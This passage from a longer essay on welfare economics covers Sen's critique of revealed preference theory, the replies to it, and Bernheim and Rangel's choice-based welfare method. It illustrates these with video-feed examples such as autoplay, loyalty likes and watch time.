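If a user's choices satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them, but "utility" here is only a score that is higher for the bundles she picks. Like WARP, GARP does not require that she benefit from them. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applies GARP and the efficiency index to a language model's choices, and computing those scores does not require deciding whether a language model has any welfare.

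A consistent compulsion would also pass this test. A user might wish she would read the articles but be unable to stop opening clips. With 12 minutes each day, she watches 12 clips when each takes one minute and 6 when each takes two. Her choices satisfy GARP with an efficiency index of 1, and the number of clips she watches can serve as her utility function.

Failing the test also doesn't show that anything went wrong for the user. Someone who reads mostly articles one day and watches mostly clips the next may like variety. Her choices would look consistent if the analyst's description of the options included what she had done the day before. Amartya Sen concluded more generally that we cannot call a set of choices inconsistent without some standard from outside those choices.

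## Deciding whether a preference is evidence of welfare: Sen's critique and the replies

Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in economics, reached that conclusion in 1993. He criticized revealed preference theory in four papers between 1973 and 1997, arguing that people choose for many reasons, of which their own welfare is only one, and that economists had hidden this by the way they defined their terms. The applications to clicks and feeds below are extensions of his arguments, since the four papers are not about online services.

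### Explaining behaviour by behaviour

In 1949 the economist Ian Little hoped to explain behaviour by referring only to behaviour (Baccelli 2013, *Le comportement et le concept de choix*). Sen (1973) attacked this ambition in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. Mentalists still object that a preference that is just a choice cannot explain that choice. The word "revealed" also suggests more than the theory allows. According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Sen argued that behaviour can reveal a ranking only if there is some inner state for it to reveal. Even then, the behaviour may not express that state, since people sometimes act to conceal what they want.

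Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, granted that revealed preference theory is not empty, because it requires choices to be consistent and observation could show that they are not. But he argued that it presumes too little, because choices are not our only source of information about what people prefer or what is good for them. He also argued that it presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's welfare may be just one.

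In 1973, Sen used the prisoner's dilemma as an example. The police question two prisoners separately. Each would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. Suppose each cares only about his own sentence, but both follow a social rule against betraying a partner, so they stay silent. An observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that each man cares about the other's sentence. But each has acted against his own preference to follow the rule, and both are better off than if they had both confessed.

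The same thing could happen between two friends who run small video channels and find each other's videos dull. Suppose the boredom of watching a video lowers the viewer's welfare by 1 unit, and having a loyal viewer raises the maker's welfare by 3 units.

| | Her friend watches | Her friend does not watch |
|---|---|---|
| She watches | 2 for each | −1 for her, 3 for her friend |
| She does not watch | 3 for her, −1 for her friend | 0 for each |

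A user would be 1 unit better off not watching, whatever her friend does. Both watch anyway out of loyalty, and each gets 2 units instead of the 0 they would get if neither watched. The platform's log shows two people who regularly finish a certain kind of video. If the ranking system responds by recommending similar videos from strangers, each one she watches leaves her 1 unit worse off, with nothing in return.

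### One ranking for four purposes

In his 1977 paper, Sen criticises a way of defining utility. Suppose economists say that a person prefers whatever she chooses, and then define her utility as a number that is higher for whatever she prefers. As long as her choices are consistent, she will then maximise her own utility whatever she does. Sen points out that this holds equally for an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant. He traces the objection to Joseph Butler, an English clergyman who argued against the same move in sermons published in 1726.

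A single ranking then has to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual behaviour. Sen wrote that someone with no use for the distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool".

Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy when other people's welfare affects her own. She acts from commitment when she chooses an option she believes is worse for her than another available one. For example, feeling sick when you hear about torture is sympathy. You show commitment if hearing about it does not make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

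Sen also told a story in which two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The reply would be fair if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because the second boy's pleasure would then have made up for the smaller apple. But his annoyance suggests that he is worse off with it and would have chosen it out of politeness, which is a commitment, even though sympathy would have led him to the same choice.

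A click made to support a friend has the same ambiguity. A user who taps "like" under a friend's song may be happier because her friend is encouraged, or she may feel obliged to support him and put up with a feed that now offers her more songs she doesn't enjoy. The log records the same tap either way. It may also miss sympathy that doesn't lead to action. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, finds two kinds of sympathy in Sen's paper, a feeling about someone else's situation and a motive to act on it. Only the second would produce a tap.

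Sympathy does less damage than commitment to the inference from choice to welfare. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, sets out three assumptions that Sen distinguished:

- **Self-centred welfare:** nothing affects how well off a person is except what she herself consumes and how rich her own life is.
- **Self-welfare goal:** her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
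- **Self-goal choice:** she bases her choices entirely on her own goal.

A platform that treats choices as evidence of welfare can drop the first assumption, because a user who is made happier by a friend's success can take that into account and still choose what is best for her. But inferring welfare from choices requires the other two assumptions, or something close to them, and a person who acts from commitment violates at least one.

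A defender of the inference could reply that people get satisfaction from keeping their commitments, so the user who supports her friend does gain. Osmani explains that Sen accepts the satisfaction but denies that it explains the behaviour, since people often do things simply because they feel they ought to, sometimes at great personal sacrifice. The reply also works only if the satisfaction always outweighs what the person gives up. Nobody can establish that from the choice alone without assuming that people always choose what is best for them, which is the point in dispute.

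Sen's 1977 argument may weaken the case for likes as evidence of welfare more than the case for watch time, even though a like is more clearly a choice. Likes, shares and comments are often visible to other people, so users may make them out of loyalty or politeness. Commitment of this kind seems less likely to explain why someone keeps watching strangers' videos alone.

Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with several and letting people rank the rankings. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier distinguished a person's ethical preferences from her personal ones, but according to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen thought this gave her no basis for choosing when the two conflicted. A ranking of rankings, or meta-ranking, could provide that basis. A user who wishes she would read the articles but keeps opening clips acts on one ranking and would rather have another.

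The preference ranking a person would like to have does not necessarily measure her welfare. Sen introduced meta-rankings to express moral judgements, and she might most admire a way of life that would be worse for her.

### Choices that change with the menu

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. His examples violate even property α, the weakest of the usual consistency conditions. Property α requires that a person who chooses an option from a menu also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Someone who picks an apple from a bowl with an apple, a pear and an orange should still pick the apple when the orange is gone.

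Now consider a polite dinner guest. When there is one apple left on the table, she takes nothing, because she does not want to seem greedy. When there are two, she takes one:

c({apple 1, apple 2, nothing}) = apple 1

c({apple 1, nothing}) = nothing

Her choices violate both property α and WARP, but her aim throughout has been to have an apple without taking the last one. Sen called this menu dependence because her ranking of the options depends on what else is on the menu.

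The same two choices also fit the earlier model of limited attention from Masatlioglu and colleagues, in which the guest may like apples best but have failed to notice the last one. An analyst who has only her choices cannot tell whether she didn't take the last apple because she was being polite or because she didn't notice it.

A menu can also convey information. In another of Sen's examples, a man would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he stays away if the acquaintance offers him tea or cocaine. He doesn't want the cocaine, but he learns something from the offer about his host, and so about what tea there would be like. Baccelli compares him to a diner based on one in a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In an unfamiliar restaurant, the diner orders fish rather than steak tartare. When he learns that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, he takes this as a sign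 of a good cook and orders the tartare.

In Sen's example, a person who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea declines when the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because the second offer changes what he believes about the acquaintance. A feed's suggestions can have the same effect. Suppose a woman with back pain finds a video of stretches and plays it. Another woman, with the same tastes and the same pain, sees that video next to one that promises to cure back pain with magnets. She decides that the site is unreliable and leaves. Although she never clicked on the magnet video, it lowered her expectations of the stretching video. Her leaving is evidence that she distrusts the site, but it is little evidence about whether good advice on stretching would help her.

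Baccelli objects that Sen's tea example depends on the order of the invitations. Once the man has learned that his acquaintance offers guests cocaine, he will presumably stay away even if the next invitation mentions only tea. His choices would then satisfy property α. The standard theory cannot represent this order because it treats the menus as a set rather than a sequence.

The objection matters in practice because platforms usually compare separate groups of users. If one group sees only the stretching video and the other sees both, the combined data may show a reversal even though no individual has reversed a choice. Testing one person with both pages would not fix this, because she would still remember the magnets after the platform removed them.

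### When it matters who chooses

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen turned to cases where people care about how an outcome comes about. A guest at a garden party can see which chair is the most comfortable. He would be delighted if the host led him to it, but he does not want to be seen rushing to it, so he sits somewhere else. His choice shows that he prefers sitting elsewhere to grabbing the best chair, but not that he would be worse off in it.

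As Osmani explains, Sen called the result alone a culmination outcome, such as the guest being in the comfortable chair. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led to the result, such as the guest hurrying to take the chair or his host insisting that he take it. A person can rank comprehensive outcomes consistently and still appear inconsistent to anyone who records only the results.

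Imagine someone who enjoys celebrity gossip but dislikes seeking it out. She never searches for it, yet watches happily when the app starts a gossip video by itself. Her viewing history suggests an interest in gossip, while her search history suggests none. Both records accurately reflect her preferences, because she cares who starts the video. The example gives autoplay some support, since the app may be doing her the same favour as the host with the chair. But someone who merely fails to stop the video would produce the same viewing history.

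In Sen's other example from 1997, a man living under an authoritarian government may read the official newspaper when he is also free to read a dissident paper or nothing. If the government bans the dissident paper, he may read nothing, because he does not want anyone to choose for him. The official paper was worth reading partly because he could have read the dissident one instead.

Sen proposed judging welfare by a person's capabilities, meaning what she is able to do and be, instead of by her choices or preferences. Sgarro and Ramachandran recommend the same standard for platforms. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, accordingly distinguished the intrinsic value of freedom from its usefulness for getting other things. Two people who watch videos all evening may have the same viewing log,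 even if one could have gone out and the other could not leave the house.

### Redescribing the options

A defender of consistency can reply that Sen describes the options too crudely. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and the guest refuses the first and accepts the second. Similarly, tea with a respectable acquaintance is different from tea with a cocaine user, and a chair you grab is different from a chair your host gives you. Once the descriptions include these differences, the contradictions disappear.

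This is a good reply to the examples from 1993 and 1997. A platform could apply it by recording what else was on the page and whether the user or the app started the video. The reply does not answer the 1977 argument, because someone who always supports her friends may already be consistent without any redescription.

The difficulty is deciding how much an option's description should include. If it can include everything else on the menu, then no option appears on two different menus, and no behaviour could violate property α or WARP. Sen similarly thought it hopeless to compare choices across menus if the meaning of each option changes with the menu.

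We therefore need a rule for which differences count. The rule should count whether another apple remains, because the guest cares about seeming greedy, and ignore whether it is a Monday, because she doesn't care about that. But this rule depends on what she cares about, which is the kind of outside standard Sen said we would need.

Baccelli reaches the same conclusion by dividing Sen's position into two claims. The negative claim is that every formal consistency condition has reasonable exceptions. The positive claim is that such a condition binds only given some assumption about the person's preferences. Redescription weakens the negative claim, because the apparent exceptions may disappear, but it strengthens the positive one.

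His example is a man who fasts by refusing food when he could eat well, but eats when there is only a little food, because going without it would no longer be a choice to fast. Baccelli suggests that the man really cares about which menu he has. Offered a choice between a full larder and a nearly empty one, he would take the full larder and then fast, and his choices between larders would satisfy property α. The comparable evidence for a feed would be users' choices between whole feeds, which a log of clicks within one feed does not contain.

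### Preferences as patterns of choice

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds to Sen's 1973 charge that revealed preference theory explains behaviour by behaviour. She argues that the charge relies on a view of explanation that the theory's defenders should reject. They should instead adopt the unificationist view, on which a theory explains by bringing many different facts under a few patterns. If one ranking fits a hundred of a user's choices from different menus, it is more informative than a list of those choices, even if it only summarises her behaviour. This seems a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but a ranking can unify a user's choices whether or not they are good for her.

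The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises the objection about beliefs that Sam and his wasabi illustrated. He borrows an example from Francesco Guala, in which Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. Similarly, someone may watch a poor video on mending a tap because she thinks the app has nothing better, when a good one is three screens further down.

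Thoma accepts that beliefs matter, but includes them in the description of the menu. Tony chose from the restaurants he believed were open, so his choice doesn't reveal whether he likes Pizza Vesuvio less. The economist has to know something about Tony's mind to describe his menu, and Thoma calls this a limited mentalism. "Preference" can still be defined solely as what he chooses, or would choose, from that menu. This answers the objection about belief and also helps with Sen's tea example, since the man's belief about his host can become part of the option he refuses.

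Hausman replies that this gives up too much of the theory's original appeal. Vincent and Tony no longer count as making the same choice, even though an observer would see them do the same thing. To find out what people believe, we usually rely on assumptions about what they want, so the theory again depends on preferences as mental states. He also argues that people have preferences between outcomes that they never get to choose between. A voter chooses only whom to vote for, but her preference about who wins explains her vote. Likewise, a user may have a clear preference about whether her feed ranks videos by watch time, though she has never had that choice.

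Even if Thoma's defence succeeds, it does not answer Sen's 1977 point that a stable pattern of choice may come from commitment, because it concerns how economists should model choices. In a separate paper on welfare economics, Thoma (2020) discusses the anti-paternalist ideal that we should judge what benefits people by their own view of their interests. She notes that the ideal does not settle which of a person's attitudes make up that view. A company that says it respects its users' choices still has to explain why their clicks express their view of their interests better than, for example, the plans they made beforehand.

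### Defining welfare as what people choose

Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) avoids Sen's question by giving "welfare" a technical meaning. On their account, when economists say that a change would raise someone's welfare, they mean that she would choose it, not that it would make her happier or improve her life in some other sense.

The position is more reasonable than it may sound, because economists often want to know which arrangements people will accept and which they will abandon. That requires knowing what people would choose, however unhappy it makes them. Gul and Pesendorfer do not think it is an economist's job to act as a therapist and improve people's preferences. They do not reject psychology altogether, though. The 2015 blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* quotes them as accepting that economists commonly take inspiration from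 psychology for their models.

Their strongest argument is that two fields cannot contradict each other if they are about different things. *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* illustrates this with someone who claims that a study of cats has disproved a theorem about prime numbers. If "welfare" means what people choose, a finding that people regret their choices can't refute an economist's statement about welfare.

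Sen's 1973 and 1977 arguments cannot refute Gul and Pesendorfer's position, because they do not claim that an inner state explains the choice or that the chooser's life goes better because of it. Sen had already described this kind of way of avoiding refutation in 1977 as an "enchanted world of definitions", and compared it to tax evasion. Schipper (2009) criticizes it from within economics, arguing that standard economic theory has content that no choice procedure could reveal, so economists already make meaningful use of evidence other than choices.

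Defining "good for users" as "what users choose" makes a platform's defence of engagement trivial. The claim that more watch time is good for users then means only that users choose to watch more. It doesn't address concerns about how the extra hours affect users' lives.

### When preferences are good evidence

Hausman's own account of preference is the one most favorable to inferring welfare from preference. He takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, a ranking of options by everything the person considers relevant to her choice, including her loyalties and moral principles. He therefore thinks Sen was wrong to say that economists use several concepts of preference. On his view, the user who plays her friend's dull video does prefer to play it, but her reason is that her loyalty outweighs her boredom, not that playing it is good for her.

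On this account, people who act from commitment are still choosing what they prefer, so the gap Sen found between choice and preference closes. But what they prefer may still not be what is good for them. Hausman gives the example of a woman who prefers that the Republicans win the United States Senate while rightly believing that the result will not affect her interests.

Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson defended the weak form of the welfare claim. They argued that a person's preferences are good evidence of her welfare if she is self-interested in the matter at hand, well informed about her options, and a good judge of what benefits her.

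Someone who picks a film for a quiet evening, in a genre she knows well and after reading a few reviews, may meet all three conditions. Someone who plays a friend's video out of loyalty does not meet the first, because she isn't choosing it for her own benefit. Someone who follows a video's false medical advice lacks good information, even if she cares about her health. Someone who knows how late it is but always underestimates how tired she will be tomorrow misjudges the effect of staying up to watch. All four can produce the same amount of watch time.

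The conditions can hold only partly, so a choice can be weak evidence of welfare. Suppose that half of the videos a user starts leave her better off, and that she finishes 80% of those and 60% of the others. Out of every 100 videos she starts, she finishes 40 that leave her better off and 30 that don't. The chance that a finished video left her better off is 40 in 70, or about 57%, compared with 50% before we knew she finished it. But if she finishes 95% of her friend's videos whether or not they leave her better off, finishing one is no evidence about her welfare.

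A platform can count how many videos she finished, but to estimate the 80% and the 60%, it needs other evidence of which videos left her better off.

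## Choosing which choices count: the method of Bernheim and Rangel

Some of that evidence may come from the same user's choices under other conditions, such as in the morning instead of late at night. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a method for drawing conclusions about welfare when such choices conflict. They outlined it in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2007) and set it out in full in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal publication 2009).

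Like Gul and Pesendorfer, Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by what people choose. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008), Bernheim gives several reasons for deferring to choice. Choice may be the best available proxy for well-being, and people may fare worse in societies that let officials overrule their choices. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick hold that people have a right to decide for themselves, even badly. Bernheim also argues that if someone always takes A over B, and nobody can get her to switch without misleading, confusing or coercing her, we can safely conclude that she is better off with A. Bernheim and Rangel develop this last idea by looking for choices that stay the same when the conditions change.

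### Separating the menu from the conditions

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a generalised choice situation (X, d), where X is the menu and d is the ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature that can change what a person chooses but that the analyst does not count as part of what the person gets. Examples are the time of the decision, the presentation of the options, and a prominent default. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from X under d. Rubinstein and Salant independently developed similar notation and call d a frame.

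Those who defended consistency against Sen needed a rule for deciding which differences belong in the description of an option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner chooses on the person's behalf. A planner choosing between a red car and a green one for her can ask which she would pick, because a red car is red whoever picks it. The hour at which she decides is a fact about her deciding, so it is no longer part of the choice when the planner decides for her. Colour therefore belongs to the menu, and the hour of choice is an ancillary condition. By this test, the length of a video belongs to the menu, and the countdown that starts the next one is an ancillary condition.

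The test doesn't suit every user. The user who enjoys gossip videos but dislikes seeking them out cares who starts the video, so her choices are consistent once we describe them fully. If we treat autoplay as an ancillary condition, we will record her choices as conflicting. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to classify such conditions differently, and say that their method works under any classification.

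The menu also depends on what the person could know about the options, so a change of mind is a conflict only if she had the same information both times. If the evening's videos turn out better than she could have expected at breakfast, she has new information, and her morning and evening decisions are not choices from the same menu.

Finally, the analyst decides which situations to accept as guidance. Bernheim and Rangel call the accepted situations the welfare-relevant domain. They assume that every finite set of options appears as a menu in at least one accepted situation, and that the person chooses something in every accepted situation.

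### A ranking without cycles

Bernheim and Rangel replace revealed preference with the unambiguous choice relation, P*. It ranks option x above y if a person never chooses y in any admitted situation where both are available. In symbols, x P* y if y ∉ C(X, d) for every admitted (X, d) whose menu X contains both, where d is the conditions of the choice and C(X, d) is the set of options she chooses. If the conditions don't affect her choices and those choices satisfy the standard axioms, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

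P* can never rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. By the first assumption, some admitted situation offers exactly a, b and c. She can't choose b, because a is available. Nor can she choose c, because b is available, or a, because c is available. She would have to choose nothing, which the second assumption rules out. The same argument works for longer circles.

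In the earlier example, a user picked the recipe from a page that also had a football clip and a news report. On pages with two items, her choices formed a circle, because she picked the recipe over the football, the football over the news, and the news over the recipe. But she took the recipe from the full page, where the news was also available, so the news does not rank above the recipe under P*. The recipe still ranks above the football and the football above the news, while the recipe and the news are not ranked against each other. An analyst who admitted only the two-item pages, perhaps because they are simpler, would violate the first assumption, and P* would be circular.

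The method of Masatlioglu and colleagues, which allows for overlooked items, showed only that the recipe ranks above the football. P* is built from the admitted choices without this allowance, so an analyst who suspects inattention has to exclude the situation in which it occurred.

Because P* can leave pairs unranked, Bernheim and Rangel need a modest notion of the best option. They call an option a weak welfare optimum on a menu if nothing else on that menu ranks above it. On the page with only the recipe and the news, both are optima, even though she always picks the news there. Their example is a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is one other flavour but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing may be best for her, since she chose it, but so may strawberry, since she takes it over every alternative when the decision is easier. Calling both optima means only that her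 choices give us no grounds for replacing either.

### The viewer's two hours

Take the viewer who planned to watch for 30 minutes and stopped after two hours. Let x be stopping after 30 minutes and y be watching for two hours, and suppose she has the same information whenever she decides. She picks x when she decides in the morning. At night she picks x if autoplay is off and y if it is on.

| Situations admitted | Her choices | Ranking under P* |
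|---|---|---|
| Morning, night with autoplay off, night with autoplay on | x, x, y | Neither ranks above the other |
| Morning, night with autoplay off | x, x | x above y |
| Night with autoplay on | y | y above x |

Her behaviour is the same in every row, and only the analyst's decision about which situations to admit changes. If the analyst admits all three, a single choice of y stops x from ranking higher, however many mornings she chooses x. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under restrictive assumptions, P* amounts to a unanimity rule. If every menu can occur under every condition, and she maximises some utility function within each condition, then x ranks above y exactly when all of those functions rank x above y. It is as if each condition brought out a different self with a veto, though the method doesn't require such selves to exist.

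A platform that turns autoplay on for everyone will have logs from the last situation only. If it infers welfare from those logs, it is in effect using only the bottom row of the table, without giving a reason for leaving out the other two situations. Bernheim's later work makes clear that an analyst can count a choice she hasn't observed by estimating what the viewer would have done, for instance from a model or from similar people. A company therefore cannot exclude the morning decision by never asking about it.

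Bernheim and Rangel also show that anything a person chooses in an admitted situation is a weak welfare optimum on that menu. x ranks above y only if she never chooses y when x is available, so choosing y over x once rules out that ranking. If y was the only option she was willing to choose, it is also what they call a strict optimum. They regard this result as a libertarian safeguard, because nobody can use P* to claim to improve on a choice that the analyst has admitted.

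A platform could exploit this result. If it can create a condition under which people keep watching, and the analyst admits that condition, then watching for two hours is an optimum, even if the videos are no better. The platform could test a hundred interfaces and need only one that keeps people watching, because admitting more situations can remove rankings from P* but never add any. This would prevent the analyst from concluding that two hours is worse than 30 minutes, but it would not show that two hours is better. To show that, the platform would have to get the analyst to exclude the choices made in the morning and at night without autoplay.

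An experiment on autoplay also cannot show by itself whether autoplay makes users better off. Bernheim and Rangel show that the welfare effect of changing only an ancillary condition is always ambiguous. If a company switches autoplay on for half its users and they watch longer, neither the company nor its critics can conclude that the switch made those users better or worse off, as long as choices made under both conditions count.

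The method is just as permissive about whole markets. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if all choices count and firms maximise profits, any perfectly competitive equilibrium is efficient in the weak sense that no feasible alternative ranks above it under P* for everyone at once. This holds however erratic the consumers are. A market with a few large platforms is not perfectly competitive, so the theorem does not show that its outcomes are efficient. But it does show how little the method rules out until someone excludes a choice situation, and Bernheim and Rangel note that exclusions create a new class of possible market failures.

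### Why a money value becomes a range

Economists often measure a benefit by how much money would make up for losing it. Standard theory assumes that this amount does not depend on the conditions under which someone asks, so it is a single number. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, describe a man with two football tickets whose selling price varies between $50 and $60 depending on the conditions. They conclude that using the tickets is worth $50 to $60 to him.

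Suppose that an app offers to close itself after 30 minutes. In the morning, our viewer would pay up to $3 for this. At night with autoplay off she would pay up to $1, and with autoplay on she would accept it only if the app paid her at least $2. Bernheim and Rangel would calculate two figures:

- If the app pays her more than $2, she accepts in all three situations. This threshold is what they call CV-A.
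- If the app charges her more than $3, she refuses in all three. This threshold, a payment to her of −$3, is CV-B.

Between these limits, her answer depends on the situation. The service is worth somewhere between −$2 and $3 to her, so we can't tell whether it helps or harms her. If we exclude the night with autoplay on, the range is $1 to $3, and the service clearly helps her. More data would not narrow either range, because the width comes from differences in her answers between conditions, not from measurement error.

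The range narrows when conditions matter less. If she would pay $2.90 in one situation, $3 in another and $3.10 in the third, the answer is almost a single price. Bernheim and Rangel prove in general that as such inconsistencies shrink, their results approach those of standard theory. A platform whose users make nearly the same choices whatever the interface could therefore use the standard method with little error.

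### Grounds for excluding a situation

Bernheim and Rangel exclude a situation mainly when the person misunderstands what she is choosing from. She may notice only some of the options, forget relevant facts, forecast the consequences badly, or have learned from experience more slowly than she could have. In their example, American visitors to Britain know that cars come from the right but step into traffic after looking only to the left, so no one would infer from this choice that they wanted to be hit.

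Evidence of a misunderstanding can be a brain scan, a test of what the person knew, or her own statement that she overlooked something. Bernheim and Rangel would provisionally label a situation suspect if there is no hard evidence but reasonable people agree that it makes clear thinking difficult. Anyone who disagrees can check whether the welfare conclusion changes when choices made in that situation are counted again.

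Bernheim and Taubinsky define a mistake more exactly, using two conditions. First, the person must choose an option in some other situation that she rejected in this one. Second, her understanding of the options must conflict with information she had, but only in the choice under suspicion, which they call characterisation failure. The definition is meant to avoid circular reasoning, in which economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, then infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

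The viewer's choices meet the first part. Whether they meet the second depends on what she believes at a quarter past ten. If she thinks she has been watching for 40 minutes when it has been 75, she misjudges how late she will be up, and there is a good case for excluding her choice on the night with autoplay on. If she knows the time, how tired she will be tomorrow and how to stop the video, that choice still counts. A company could get some evidence on this by asking a sample of viewers how long they think they have been watching and comparing their answers with its logs.

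Other features of a feed can be judged in the same way:

- **Misleading titles:** a click on an inaccurate title is a mistake if an accurate description was available to the user and she would have skipped the video had she understood it. If she had no way of knowing, she chose from a menu that differed from the one she would have faced with better information.
- **Hidden settings:** someone who doesn't realise that she can turn autoplay off misunderstands her options, provided that the information was there for her to find.
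- **Unpredictable recommendations:** not knowing what comes next is no misunderstanding, because nobody has told her. Expecting the next video to be far better than her experience gives her reason to expect is one.
- **Notifications:** a reminder may cast doubt on the choices she made without it, if she had forgotten that a programme she wanted to see was available.

Bernheim and Rangel had earlier argued for a broader exclusion in the case of addictive drugs. They cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated use makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction around cues associated with the drug. They therefore disregard choices made around those cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. The same argument could be made about choices prompted by the sound of a notification, but it would require similar evidence about feeds, which heavy use alone would not provide.

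The method is harder to apply to a common complaint about feeds, that people know exactly what they are doing and cannot stop. Bernheim and Rangel mention in a footnote that impairments which prevent people from doing what they want might also be relevant. Bernheim and Taubinsky are more sceptical about weakness of will. Calling the viewer weak-willed assumes that her plan expresses her real aims and that her behaviour at night does not, which her choices can't establish. Bernheim points out that deciding in advance avoids temptation, but that a person may only fully appreciate a pleasure when it is in front of her.

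Bernheim and Rangel argue that the viewer cannot settle the question herself by deciding in the morning whether autoplay will be on that night, because that decision is just one more choice situation. Counting it alongside the others cannot resolve a conflict between them, and if we let it overrule them, we give a morning decision special authority without saying why. Asking her which decision should have authority would add another choice with the same problem. Leaving autoplay on in her settings does not settle the matter either. Bernheim would treat the setting and the viewing that follows as a single decision in two stages.

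Bernheim and Rangel also don't think we can go with what she does most often. Counting conditions proves little, because a company can create many versions of the same condition. Counting occasions would favour whichever interface the company uses every night, and a rare condition may be the one in which she thinks most clearly. They also consider keeping only situations in which her choices are consistent with each other, but any single choice is consistent with itself, so both of the smaller sets of situations in the table would pass this test.

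### Objections and Bernheim's replies

P* may rank too few options to be useful, as Bernheim and Rangel's own results for a common model of self-control illustrate. In that model, whenever a person decides, she multiplies the value of everything after today by an extra factor, β. Suppose that β is 0.95, that each period is a day, and that she otherwise hardly discounts the future. When all situations count, to rank one option above another we must give a benefit 30 days away a weight of about 21% (0.95 to the power of 30) in the first option and 95% in the second. If those are the only benefits, the first must be more than four times as large as the second. This is because the situations include long series of decisions in which she could put things off day after day and end up with the smaller benefit. Bernheim and Rangel accept that P* may then help with short-term procrastination but not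 with planning for retirement.

Bernheim and Taubinsky answer that no acceptable ranking could do better with the same choices. They require that a ranking have no cycles, that it put x above y if she never chooses y when x is available, and that it never put another option on a menu above the one she chose from it. Only P* meets all three requirements. The second requires every ranking in P*, and the third rules out any others, because if P* does not rank x above y, she sometimes chose y when x was available.

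This argument for P* is convincing once we have fixed the domain. An analyst who wants a single number for the viewer instead of a range could estimate the probability that each choice was a mistake and take an average. Bernheim and Taubinsky object that this assumes the viewer has a single true preference, when she may be forming a new judgement each time.

Their argument also shows why the exclusions matter so much. If P* follows automatically from the admitted choices, then the dispute about autoplay is over which choices to admit. Bernheim and Taubinsky regard this as a strength, because their method requires analysts to state their judgements about what to admit and allows others to try different ones. Other methods make the same judgements inside a model of the mind, where they are harder to see. But their rules are not neutral when the evidence is unclear, because they follow Bernheim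 in presuming that a choice counts unless there is clear evidence of a mistake. A platform benefits from that presumption whenever nobody has studied what its users understand, and the platform is usually in the best position to study this.

The method also cannot detect harm from a choice that a person makes in every situation. Dalton and Ghosal note considerable evidence that people systematically act against their own best interest. If a user watches for two hours in the morning, at night, and with autoplay on or off, the method ranks watching above stopping, even if it is ruining her sleep. Bernheim and Taubinsky accept this, saying that if she stands by a choice under all conditions, we have no empirical basis for claiming that she judges another option to be better. That is a reasonable limit on claims about her judgement, but someone who thinks that welfare can differ from a person's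 judgement of it will want other evidence.

The user who plays a friend's dull videos out of loyalty raises a similar problem. Bernheim and Taubinsky assume that people choose what they judge best for their own well-being, but Sen used examples of commitment to argue that people often do not. Bernheim and Taubinsky would probably reply by broadening the idea of well-being. They describe a vegan who cooks with olive oil although she would enjoy butter more, and argue that her welfare should reflect her moral aims as well as her enjoyment. If loyalty counts in the same way, playing the videos is good for the user, but only in a sense that includes fulfilling duties she would rather not have.

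Bernheim has continued to revise and defend the approach. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), he wrote that he no longer agreed with everything he had argued before. In *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), he responded to the economist Robert Sugden, who proposes instead to judge policies by the opportunities they give people.

His most recent work addresses cases in which the act of choosing itself affects welfare. Bernheim and Taubinsky had given the example of a woman who always splits a sum of money equally with a friend because she would feel responsible for leaving him with nothing. She secretly wishes someone else would give her all of it. No choice we offer her can reveal this, since she would be responsible for that choice too. Likewise, a viewer who has to press a button to keep watching might stop after 30 minutes because pressing it makes her feel guilty,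 yet be happier if the videos continued on their own. Her choices with autoplay off would then understate how much autoplay benefits her.

In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024), Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky found that revealed-preference methods mismeasure welfare in experiments of this kind, even when people can choose between menus. They propose describing options by the sensations they produce, such as guilt, pride or anxiety, and combining people's choices with their reports of how they feel. In 2008, Bernheim had argued that self-reported happiness cannot identify well-being without unreasonable assumptions. The newer method still uses choices, but no longer treats them as sufficient to measure welfare.

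## Other rules for choosing which choices count, and the case against choosing

Bernheim and Rangel's method can rank our viewer's two hours of watching against the 30 minutes she planned only if she misunderstands her options. Other economists make stronger assumptions to rank the two, while Robert Sugden and his co-authors argue that there may be no correct ranking.

### Warning signs

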